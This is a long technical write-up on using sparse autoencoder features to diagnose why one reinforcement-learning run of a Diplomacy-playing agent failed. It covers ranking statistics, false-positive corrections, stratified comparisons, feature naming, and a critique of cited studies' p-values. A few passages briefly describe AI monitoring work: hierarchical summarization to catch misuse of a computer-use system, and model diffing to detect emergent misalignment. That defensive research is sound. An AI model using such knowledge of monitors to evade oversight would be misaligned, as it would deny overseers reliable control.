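An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstructions from an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those from the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the smaller-data SAE's features were a strict match. With 50 million tokens, 29% were.

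### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that fully trained SAEs often don't easily beat SAEs with random parts on common tests, as they should if training teaches them real concepts. In one baseline, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to a random starting point. In another, the encoder directions stayed random and only the thresholds and the decoder were trained.

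| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict where features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters for editing a model through its features. It matters much less for comparing transcripts, which doesn't involve changing Gemma. For that comparison, each feature needs to be active on the text its label describes, which depends on the encoder.

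The random encoder is therefore the most informative baseline for text labels, and training clearly improved on it. Only about 30% of the random encoder's features scored above 0.7 for their labels, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. But 30% is still a lot for random patterns, so a sensible-looking label doesn't prove that the SAE learned a real concept. A developer should check important labels against transcripts that the labelling model hasn't seen. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

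Their experiment with artificial data raises a more serious problem for diagnosing failed runs. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and checked how many each SAE recovered. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, the two designs that Gemma Scope 2 combines, recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of each other, so the percentages may not apply to real data. But if SAEs trained on real data also favour common concepts, they may have no feature for a fault specific to one training environment. Finding no difference between two runs would then be weak evidence that they behaved alike.

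Benchmarks offer limited help in choosing a better SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, and concluded that two should be abandoned. Both remove features and measure the effect on a classifier. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE received more training. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, also ranked a perfect artificial SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones.

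These failures matter little for labelling text, which doesn't involve removing features. Sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few features can detect a given concept, is much closer to what a reader model's SAE has to do. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. When Chanin repeated it with different random seeds, the score for a single feature varied by only about 0.2%.

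Even this measure did not reliably distinguish SAEs of similar design. When Chanin compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, only seven of 34 scores differed by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A developer therefore has little basis for choosing between similar, well-made SAEs. It would be more useful to repeat the comparison of the two runs with a second SAE and see whether the same behaviour stands out. Gemma Scope 2 makes this easier because it includes SAEs trained from different random seeds for one combination of size and sparsity at layer 31.

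## Ranking features by how far the two runs differ

To compare the runs, a developer first has to reduce the SAE's token-by-token strengths to one number per feature per game, then score each feature by how much its numbers differ between the runs. The methods chosen for these two steps affect which features rank highest, which matters because few people read far down a list of 262,000 features.

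### From tokens to one number per game

Yan and colleagues summarised each game in four ways: whether the feature was active at all, its maximum strength, the sum of its strengths, and their mean (the sum divided by the number of tokens the agent wrote). Three invented games show how these measures can conflict.

| Invented game | Active | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, strength 2 on ten of them | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.02 |
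| 2,000 tokens, strength 2 on twenty of them | 1 | 2 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 tokens, strength 8 on one of them | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.004 |

The agent behaves the same way in the first two games, but the second is twice as long, so its sum is twice as large. In the run that Good Start Labs describes, the number of turns per game nearly doubled, which would nearly double the sum for any habit with a constant rate per turn. Yan and colleagues found that about 60% of features increased with training step, and longer games may partly explain this.

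The mean corrects for length, but it can hide behaviour that happens a fixed number of times. If a model ends ten phases in every game and starts writing twice as much between them, its mean for ending phases falls by half.

Ranking by the maximum puts the third game first because of a single token, which may be a stray activation. It also can't distinguish a game with one duplicate message from a game with fifty.

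Recording only whether a feature was active gives the most readable result, a percentage of games. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, recommends this for economists who analyse survey answers, partly because researchers don't yet understand what the size of an activation means. The measure suits short texts better than long games. With 50 of 262,000 features active per token, an average feature is active on about one token in 5,200. If the agent writes 10,000 tokens in a game and the activations fall at random, that feature will appear in 85% of games, and in 98% if the agent writes twice as much. The measure could also have missed the fault in the failed run, because a feature for ending a phase would count as active whether the agent ended one phase per game or ten.

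Studies of other tasks disagree on which measure works best. In *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features to search documents, sums worked slightly better than maximums, probably because sums count repeated weak activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that yes-or-no features classified texts better than word counts or the model's raw activations. Yan and colleagues got the highest share of useful hypotheses from sums, but they kept all four measures because each picked out different kinds of features. When two runs have games of different lengths, it makes sense to compute at least the sum and the mean. If a feature differs in its sum but not its mean, one run probably just produced more text.

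### Five ways to score a feature

Let x be a feature's number for one game, and let n_G and n_F be the numbers of games from the good run and the failed run. The simplest score is the difference in frequency:

(good games with x > 0) / n_G − (failed games with x > 0) / n_F

The difference in means uses the strengths as well:

x̄_G − x̄_F

Some features have much larger activations than others, so a ranking by raw means will put those features near the top. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation across all games corrects for this.

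AUC for run identity compares every good game with every failed game:

AUC = (pairs where the good game is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n_G × n_F)

This measure uses only the order of the values, so the feature's scale and any single extreme game have little effect on it. Features that are stronger in the failed run come last, so a developer should read both ends of the list.

Spearman correlation with step measures how consistently a feature rises or falls during one run. It ranks the games by x and by training step, then correlates the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this gives

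ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a game's two ranks. The result is 1 for a feature that always rises and −1 for one that always falls. Yan and colleagues also used isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never reverses direction. Neither measure compares the runs, so a feature that rises equally in both gets a high score.

To find features on which the runs move apart, Yan and colleagues combined the two ideas. At each step t, they took the gap between the runs' means,

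Δ_t = x̄_G,t − x̄_F,t

and then scored how the gap changed with step, for example by the Spearman correlation between Δ_t and t. This good-minus-bad score is high when the feature becomes steadily stronger in the good run relative to the failed one. The features it found were about as likely to yield useful hypotheses as those the team found by correlating with step or reward.

### A worked example

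The following numbers are invented. Each run has six steps with one game per step, and the rewards are equal until step 4.

| | Good run, steps 1–6 | Failed run, steps 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Ends the phase | 1, 1, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Writes in French | 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mentions captured centres | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

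The feature for ending the phase starts to differ between the two runs at step 3, one step before the reward does. The feature for writing in French differs from the start, and the one for mentions of captured centres simply follows the reward.

| Score | Ends the phase | Writes in French | Mentions captured centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in frequency | 0 points | **100 points** | 0 points |
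| Difference in means | **3.83** | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| AUC for run identity | 0.83 | **1.00** | 0.67 |
| Spearman with step, good run | 0.99 | 0.10 | **1.00** |
| Good-minus-bad score | **0.99** | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Each feature ranks first on at least one score. AUC and frequency rank the French feature first, although the gap between the runs on this feature never changes and the failed run kept up for three steps without it. Spearman correlation ranks captured centres first, but a country that is winning has more captures to mention, so this feature is probably a result of success.

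The good-minus-bad score ranks the feature for ending the phase first, as a developer would want, but only narrowly. Its lead over the feature for captured centres comes entirely from the number of steps on which the gap between the runs is tied at zero, which is a poor reason to rank it higher. An early split doesn't by itself raise the score either. If the gap had jumped from 0 to 5 at step 2 and stayed there, the score would be only 0.65, well below that of the feature that follows reward.

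Calculating a separate AUC for each step solves this problem. The AUC for ending the phase moves away from 0.5 at step 3, the AUC for captured centres does so at step 4, and the AUC for French is 1 at every step. Yan and colleagues plotted the AUC of their 20-feature classifier this way, and a developer could plot the same curve for every feature near the top of any ranking.

Differences at the first step are worth examining separately, because the model plays those games before training has changed it. If both runs start from the same model, their games at this step should differ only by chance. If the model writes in French from the first step in only one run, the developer should check whether both runs had the same prompt, environment and sampling settings.

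### How well frequency differences recover known differences

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of ranking features by frequency. When they had more than two sets of texts, they compared each feature's frequency in the target set with its highest frequency in any other set. To compare real chatbots, they kept up to 200 features whose frequencies differed by at least 3 percentage points, relabeled them, and had a language model merge the labels into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checked every response against each hypothesis.

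On the sets with known differences, the SAE scored 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. For the tone sets, GPT-4o had rewritten 500 chatbot answers in 13 styles. When the researchers gave the same sets to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference, it scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones. So when the difference is obvious and the texts are short, asking a language model works about as well as using the SAE, or better.

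On the chatbot comparisons, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than those of two language-model baselines. Both baselines compared answers to the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered the differences. The SAE also used fewer tokens, in millions:

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual chatbots against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
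| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without an added prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

This is the basis for the claim that the SAE uses 2 to 8 times fewer tokens. The count doesn't measure monetary cost, and it treats a token processed by the Llama reader the same as one processed by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The SAE saves the most tokens in comparisons of many models, because it processes each answer once, while the baselines reprocess it for every comparison.

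Two training runs are more like LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, one of which is a fine-tuned version of the other. There the saving was about twofold, and when only two sets were compared, the SAE's hypotheses covered the differences about as well as the baselines' or slightly worse. But a developer who wants to compare the runs at each of 25 steps, or add a third run later, can reuse the saved features. The baselines would also need some changes because, unlike answers to the same prompt, games of Diplomacy don't come in matched pairs.

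### Chance findings among 262,000 features

A difference of 3 points can easily be luck. With 900 games per run, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points for a feature active in half the games. About a fifth of such features would differ by more than 3 points even if the runs behaved identically.

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the runs don't really differ. If a developer tests 262,000 features and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 13,000 will pass by chance. Carlson gives a smaller example in which 100 of 10,000 concepts truly differ. Even if the test finds all 100, it also accepts 5% of the other 9,900, so 495 of the 595 accepted concepts (83%) are false positives.

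The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 2 in 10 million here. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it misses smaller differences between the runs. For a feature active in about half the games, the runs would have to differ by roughly 12 percentage points with 900 games each. At a single step with 36 games per run, they would have to differ by about 60 points. Using all 128 games at that step would lower this to about 33 points, which is a good reason to process every game around the step where the runs start to differ.

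A developer looking for leads can tolerate a few false ones. Carlson's method limits the chance of k or more false findings, for a small k, such as 5, that the researcher picks in advance. It also uses resampling to estimate how the features vary together, so it can be less strict than a correction that assumes the worst case. Before testing, Carlson drops features that are never active in the data, because they can't differ.

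Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, synthetic copies that relate to the other features as the originals do but have no link of their own to the label. The method keeps a feature only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy. With a target of 10%, it kept 129 of 512 features for recognising sentiment, so about 13 could be false. Building the copies requires a model of how all the features vary together, for which Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation. This approximation is a poor match for features that are usually zero and would be much harder to fit to 262,000 features than to 512.

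Splitting the data is simpler. A developer can rank the features on half the games and test only the top 20 on the other half, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 instead of 2 in 10 million.

The good-minus-bad score needs particular care because it is based on only 25 points, one for each step. Even if the gaps were independent random numbers, the best of 262,000 features would reach a correlation of nearly 0.8 by chance. Real gaps aren't independent, because each step's model is a small change from the last, so a habit that drifts at random in one run can widen the gap for many steps in a row and produce a high score.

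### Games that share a group or a run

The calculations above also treat each game as independent evidence. Yan and colleagues used the same random seed for the other players in all 16 games of each GRPO group, so games in a group may resemble each other. If Germany attacks early in one game, it may do so in several, and a feature for pleading with Germany will be active in all of them.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, gives the usual correction for this, called the design effect:

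1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of games per group and ρ is the correlation between games in the same group (not the Spearman correlation above). If ρ is 0.2 and m is 16, the design effect is 4, so 128 games carry as much information as 32 independent ones, and the standard error is twice what it would be if all 128 were independent. A difference that seemed to be four standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.00006, is then only two standard errors away, with a p-value of about 0.05. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but a developer can estimate ρ for each feature from the saved games.

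Other experiments with language models show that treating related samples as independent can make results look more precise than they are. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models five times on each of 15 tasks, and intervals that treated every attempt as independent were about 1.5 times too narrow. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting each generated answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

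The data-engineering study used a cluster bootstrap. A developer could apply it here by drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score thousands of times, so that the spread of the results reflects the similarity within groups. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups, and a single training step has only eight per run. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to give 5% false positives can give 8% to 12%.

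Carlson suggests placebo tests, in which the researcher assigns labels at random and counts the resulting "discoveries". For training runs, a developer could randomly split the good run's groups into two halves at each step and rank the features as if the halves were two runs. Any real difference should score well above the best placebo feature. Each group needs to stay whole in the split because Carlson's procedure assumes independent texts.

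None of this measures how far two runs drift apart by chance, since all the games in a run come from the same training history. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) deals with a similar problem among agents that influence each other, and its main tests count each run of eight agents as one observation. By that standard, Yan and colleagues had one observation of each kind of run, however many games they saved.

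### Comparing games within strata

Even a difference that isn't due to chance may only reflect how long the games last. Suppose that in both runs a threat feature is active in 10% of early phases and 40% of late ones. If 70% of the good run's phases are late but only 40% of the failed run's are, the feature will be active in 31% of the good run's phases and 22% of the failed run's. The agents in the two runs are equally threatening at each stage of the game, and the 9-point difference exists only because the good run's games last longer.

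The remedy is to compare the runs within strata, which are subsets of the data with the same step, game phase or range of lengths. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) introduces two ways to do this with SAE features. Both use the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero and leaves a short list of useful features.

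One method is within-stratum demeaning. Let z be a feature's value in one text, and let y be 1 for the good run and 0 for the failed run. The method subtracts the average of each within the text's stratum g,

z̃ = z − z̄_g and ỹ = y − ȳ_g

and fits the lasso to what remains. In the threat example, the runs have the same average within each kind of phase, so the difference disappears. A stratum with texts from only one run contributes nothing, because ỹ is zero for all of them. If the failed run never reaches the eighth phase, the method can't compare the runs there. Xu and colleagues also give texts from rare strata more weight so that common strata don't dominate the result.

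Demeaning assumes that a difference points the same way in every stratum. The reward in Diplomacy gives a reason to doubt this, since messages earn reward in movement phases and lose it in retreat and adjustment phases. A good run might learn to send more messages in movement phases and fewer in the others, and the two changes could cancel in the average. The second method handles this with an interaction term. For a stratum marker c, which is 1 in movement phases and 0 otherwise, the model is

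s = βz + δc + γzc

where a higher s makes the good run more likely. The feature's weight is β outside movement phases and β + γ within them. With β = −1 and γ = 2, more messages point to the failed run outside movement phases and to the good run within them. The method ranks each feature by the larger of β and γ, ignoring their signs.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress, which they arranged into two sets with known differences. In one test, the differences of interest were in social policy, and they made social policy bills progressively rarer in one set. In the other, every difference reversed direction between bills from before and after 2011. The scores below measure how closely the hypotheses matched the true differences, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten repetitions. The last row shows how a language model scored when given examples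 of exactly the right contrast.

| Method | Social policy at 50% | Social policy at 20% | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Demeaning with reweighting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Interaction terms | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Examples of the right contrast | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Each method worked well on the problem it was designed for and no better than the ordinary lasso on the other. Interaction terms do poorly with rare strata because they add a new variable for every pair of feature and stratum marker, and most of those variables are nearly always zero. Demeaning without reweighting scored only 0.52 when social policy was at 20%, so much of the gain came from the weights. The texts were short with clear topics, and the SAE used one summary vector per document, so the results may not carry over to long games with features for each token.

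The developer still has to choose the strata. As Xu and colleagues point out, their methods can't identify which variables matter or correct for one the researcher left out, and very fine strata contain too few texts to compare. Stratifying can also hide the fault. If the failed run's games were short because the model didn't end its phases, comparing only games of equal length would remove much of the difference the developer is looking for. Training step is a safe choice because nothing the agent does in a game can change which step the game belongs to. Length and phase are better used for a second ranking beside the first. A feature that drops off the list when the developer controls for length might be a by-product of longer games or the reason one run's games were longer.

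## Naming the features and checking that the names help

A ranking produces only feature numbers, such as 61985, so a developer has to know what each feature responds to before using it to form ideas about a failed run. Language models can write the names, but a name may be wrong, or correct but unhelpful. Yan and colleagues tested their feature names with experts, language-model judges, volunteers and an untrained agent. Most of the tests concerned how play changed between early and late training in the good run, and none checked whether a hypothesis explained why the other run failed.

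### How a language model names a feature

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that Yan and colleagues followed. The software runs the SAE over a large body of text and collects passages where each feature is active. It then shows a language model 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asks for a short description of the pattern. This costs about $200 per million features, so naming all 262,000 would cost around $50.

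Names based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly are precise but often too narrow. If the strongest passages for a threat feature all mention Burgundy, the model may name it "threats over Burgundy". Passages from the whole range of activation strengths give broader names, which are sometimes too vague to be useful. Jiang and colleagues also include ten passages where the feature is inactive, which helps show the model what the name should exclude.

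Some features are hard to name from the text that activates them because they relate to what comes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in the preceding text. A reader model could have a similar feature that activates just before a tool call, on words that have nothing obvious in common.

Researchers usually score a name by how well it predicts the feature's activity. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the standard test, in which a language model uses only the name to predict which tokens in a new text activate the feature. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less compute. In detection, the model decides whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it decides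 whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.

Fuzzing and detection are both worth running because a name can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a feature is active on "your", but only in offers of alliance. The name "the word 'your'" could do well on fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but badly on detection because many other passages contain the word. When people rated how well 81 names fitted the text, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

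A low score doesn't prove that the feature is meaningless. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that these tests measure the feature indirectly, so the score also depends on how the name was produced.

### Grouping features into hypotheses

Yan and colleagues told the naming model that the text came from an agent playing Diplomacy. For each feature, the model described the tokens, the contexts in which they appeared, and anything they revealed about the agent's behaviour. It also rated each feature from 1 to 5 on how consistent its tokens were, how consistent its contexts were, and how interesting it was. The interest scale ran from 1 for punctuation to 5 for a failure mode or a bug in the environment.

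Many correctly named features were still uninformative on their own, so the researchers added a step called Meta-Autointerp. It drops features that score below 3 for interest and uses a language model to sort the rest into groups with similar contexts and behaviour. All the features in a group must change in the same direction during training. The model then writes one hypothesis for each group, such as "increases with training: adopts an imperial persona", and gives example words.

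That hypothesis came from a group of four features, including ones for Napoleon, royal titles and empire. Together, they show that the agent, which was playing France, had started to write like an emperor, whereas a single feature for the word "empire" might mean only that it was discussing the map. All four features became stronger during training, and those for empire and royal titles rose sharply at step 13.

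The researchers confirmed the trend without the SAE. They had a language model list 20 to 50 keywords for each feature, then counted those keywords in the agent's messages and diary entries. They adjusted the counts for the length and number of these texts, so longer games can't easily explain the increase. Peng and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which a researcher uses a feature to find a concept and then looks for that concept in the text without using the activations.

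Grouping features seems to matter more than filtering out uninteresting ones. When Yan and colleagues applied the filter to single features, more of them passed the judge test described below, but still fewer than the groups. Groups did about as well without the filter as with it. A developer investigating a failed run may therefore want to leave the filter off. A feature for finish_phase could indicate a serious fault, but a naming model could easily mistake it for formatting and give it a 1.

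The prompts may also have influenced what the pipeline found. Their example of a highly interesting feature was one for "our", "my" and "your" in offers of alliance, and their example of a good group used the same feature. One of the most successful hypotheses in the later tests was that the agent increasingly used possessive language to divide the map into "my territory" and "your domain". The researchers may have known about this habit before they wrote the prompts. If so, the hypothesis isn't good evidence of what the method finds unaided.

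### Summarising the games instead

For comparison, Yan and colleagues built a pipeline that uses only language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game, reducing it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then combined the 36 game summaries from each step into one 10,000-token summary. Claude Opus 4.5 used the resulting 50 summaries to generate 14 hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour changed.

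The design adapts one that Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues developed at Anthropic to find misuse of an AI system that operates computers (*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, 2025). Their design can catch misuse that looks harmless in any single interaction, such as a user having the system click on advertisements thousands of times. Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found summaries of summaries harder to check.

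In the Diplomacy version, each step summary is about 180 times shorter than the games it covers, so it can easily omit small habits. The instructions required exact quotes of messages and diary entries but not of calls to finish_phase. A summary could therefore describe everything else in a phase without recording whether the agent ended it properly. The pipeline did detect a different tool problem, the agent's struggle to submit valid orders early in training.

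### Experts and language-model judges

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses: 20 from grouped features, 20 from single features and all 14 from the summariser. They saw three examples of each and didn't know which method had produced it. They answered yes or no to whether each hypothesis was helpful (worth exploring further) and whether it was interpretable (clear enough to apply to new examples).

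The judge test measured whether a hypothesis helped language models tell early samples from late ones. Each question contained two 250-token samples, one from the first five steps and one from the last five. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast) guessed which came later, or in some cases earlier, with and without the hypothesis.

| Source of hypothesis | Experts: helpful | Experts: interpretable | Judges: significant improvement |
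|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Summariser | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The experts liked the summariser's hypotheses best, but these helped the judges least. This is probably partly because the summariser described plans, such as offering peace before an attack, that rarely fit into 250 tokens. The experts also preferred grouped features to single ones, but this preference is hard to interpret because the single features were a random sample from the 200 with the strongest trends, while the groups contained only features that had passed the filter for interest.

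Yan and colleagues used McNemar's test to decide whether a hypothesis helped. The test ignores questions that the judge got right both times or wrong both times. If the hypothesis made no difference, the remaining answers should be as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With 12 corrections and 3 new mistakes, for example, the p-value is about 0.035.

The researchers pooled the three judges' answers, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, if a hypothesis leads one judge to make six corrections and one new mistake, the p-value is 0.125. If the other two judges answer identically, pooling gives 18 corrections and three mistakes, with a p-value of 0.0015, even though there are no new samples. The real judges didn't always agree, but the hypotheses raised their agreement from 0.04 to 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is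 perfect. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypotheses carry real information, but it also means that the pooled answers were far from independent.

Some of the published p-values are difficult to reconcile with the reported design, which tested each hypothesis on 50 pairs. With that sample size, an improvement of 35 percentage points would have a p-value of about 0.02 at most, but the paper gives 0.071 for a single feature with that improvement. None of the three single features or six summariser hypotheses it lists is significant, although nine single features and three summariser hypotheses reportedly passed. The figures of 45% and 21% are therefore less certain than they look.

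### Samples chosen to contain the behaviour

A bigger problem is how the researchers chose the samples. To test a hypothesis that a behaviour increased, they took the late sample from a passage where the feature was active and the early one at random. The judge could then answer correctly by picking whichever sample matched the description.

Suppose imperial language appears in 10% of late samples and 2% of early ones. With random pairs, a judge who picks the sample with imperial language, and guesses when both or neither have it, will be right 54% of the time. With pairs chosen so that the late sample always contains it, the same judge will be right 99% of the time, and would be even if imperial language appeared in 2% of samples at both stages. A good result therefore shows that the name fits the passages where the feature is active. Evidence that the behaviour changed during training has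 to come from elsewhere, such as the keyword counts.

Yan and colleagues also tried choosing both samples at random. They report in an appendix that features then improved accuracy by 7.0 points on average, compared with 8.0 when the samples were chosen to match. For the summariser, the average improvement was 8.3 points with either method.

These averages are far below the gains for individual grouped hypotheses. The five that the paper lists improved accuracy by between 34 and 53 points, with self-correction in mid-thought ("Wait—") at the top and imperial role-play at 46.8. If the 8-point average covered all 29 grouped hypotheses, the other 24 would average only half a point, which doesn't fit with 26 of the 29 being significant. The average probably covers single features instead, which would mean that the paper has no result from random pairs for its most successful kind of hypothesis.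 The summariser's average was slightly higher than that of the features, so its lower success rate doesn't show that its hypotheses were less helpful on average.

Yan and colleagues also ran the judge test on hypotheses about the difference between the good and failed runs. A hypothesis could still pass by helping a judge tell samples apart, even if it was unrelated to the failure.

### What happened when people tried

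In the human study, 32 volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, 12 from the SAE and six from the summariser. Each volunteer judged up to five pairs of samples without help, then the same pairs with a hypothesis. Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses raised accuracy, but only one of the summariser's six did.

| Hypothesis | Source | Direction | Correct with hypothesis | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
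| Divides the map into spheres | SAE | Increases | 100% | +52 |
| Focuses attacks on Germany | Summariser | Increases | 89% | +41 |
| Imperial role-play | SAE | Increases | 83% | +35 |
| Tool and environment errors | SAE | Decreases | 25% | −23 |
| Writes in foreign languages | SAE | Increases | 20% | −28 |
| Early elimination | Summariser | Decreases | 20% | −28 |
| Trouble submitting orders | Summariser | Decreases | 0% | −48 |

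Averaged over all 18 hypotheses, accuracy was about 48%, the same as without any help. The SAE hypotheses averaged 57% and the summariser's 32%.

The hypothesis about tool errors is the closest to the fault in the failed run, and it made people less accurate. But the 277 answers were spread over 18 hypotheses, and about half were given without help, which leaves only around eight assisted answers per hypothesis. Someone guessing at random would get two or fewer of eight right about one time in seven. Yan and colleagues also seem to have compared every hypothesis with the same overall baseline of about 48%, though their design allowed a comparison on identical pairs. If the pairs for tool errors were unusually difficult, the hypothesis may not have reduced accuracy.

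The direction of change may explain more. Only three of the 18 hypotheses described something that decreases with training, and none of them scored above 25%. Volunteers were asked which sample came later, so if they saw a tool error in one sample, the correct answer was the other one. They may have recognised the tool errors but chosen the sample that matched the description. Asking which sample came earlier would be an easy way to check.

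The judges and volunteers agreed on some hypotheses. The hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres improved the judges' accuracy by 41.7 points and the volunteers' by 52. But the hypothesis about foreign languages improved the judges' accuracy by 34 points and reduced the volunteers' by 28. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to the behaviour being rare, since several of the pairs shown to volunteers contained no foreign language. But the researchers had selected samples where the features were active, so some features in the group may have responded to something other than foreign languages, which would make the name inaccurate.

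Short samples also made the task harder for the volunteers, who had 250 tokens and a few minutes to spot a subtle change in tone. A language model could check every word against the description. The language model judges also saw 50 pairs per hypothesis, while the volunteers saw only five, so a few unhelpful pairs affected the human results much more.

People and models tend to agree on the simpler question of whether a feature's name fits a text. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini used feature names to predict which texts would activate a feature, and their answers matched 97.3% of the time. The volunteers had to go further and work out what a match implied about training.

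### Giving the hypotheses to an untrained agent

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve play. They took a Qwen3 model that hadn't been trained on Diplomacy and added ten hypotheses, each with three examples, to its instructions for playing France. Its average score was 43.65, which was 14.2% higher than its average of 38.20 with the standard instructions.

The paper reports a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006, but these don't match the number of games it describes. For two groups of n games with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the statistic is

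t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

The standard deviations were 8.06 and 2.24. With 20 games per group, the t-statistic is 2.91. According to the text, each group had ten games, which would give a t-statistic of 2.06 and a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Either the researchers ran 40 games and described them as 20, or they used the wrong n in the calculation.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the hypotheses. The agent received 30 passages written by a trained model, many with specific plans for France, while the control agent received no extra text. Some passages also didn't fit their headings. For example, one under "Calculated Risk-Taking" includes the advice "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". A fairer test would give the control agent the same amount of text, chosen at random from trained games. The researchers also added all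 ten hypotheses at once, so the result doesn't show which ones helped.

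## Comparing the trained models instead of their transcripts

If the developer saved checkpoints from both runs, they can run both trained models on the same text, and any difference in activations must come from the weights. For example, they could run both models on a saved Diplomacy game up to the point where France should end its phase, then compare the activations on the last token. The length of the games and the behaviour of the opponents can't explain a difference there.

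Using the same text for both models also removes some evidence. If the failed run's environment rejected valid tool calls, this comparison can show only what the model learned from the rejections. At least one of the models will be processing text it would not have generated.

A useful check that needs no SAE is to list the points in a text where the two models' probabilities for the next token differ most. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. *SAE on activation differences*, a short study of a base model and its chat version, uses this measure to choose which tokens to examine. In the Diplomacy games, such a list might have pointed directly to finish_phase. Features become more useful when the list is long and has no obvious pattern.

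### One SAE for both models

The simplest way to compare features is to run one SAE on both models' activations and rank the features by how much their strength or frequency differs between the models. A separate SAE for each model wouldn't work, because feature 500 in one would have no relation to feature 500 in the other.

The SAE needs to cover whatever training added. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* pooled activations from the starting model and all the later checkpoints, put them on a common scale, and trained a single SAE on the pool, which was then frozen and applied to every checkpoint. The paper used only the activations on the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so its method could miss a habit that appears halfway through a long game.

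Using a ready-made SAE for the starting model saves compute, but the SAE may have no feature for a newly learned behaviour. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried this approach with Gemma 2 2B and could not interpret the features that seemed specific to the chat model. They note that OpenAI had used it successfully to detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly more broadly. One possible explanation they give for their own result is that the base and chat models differ too much. Two reinforcement-learning runs from the same model may differ less, which would make the approach more promising.

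### Retraining one SAE in stages

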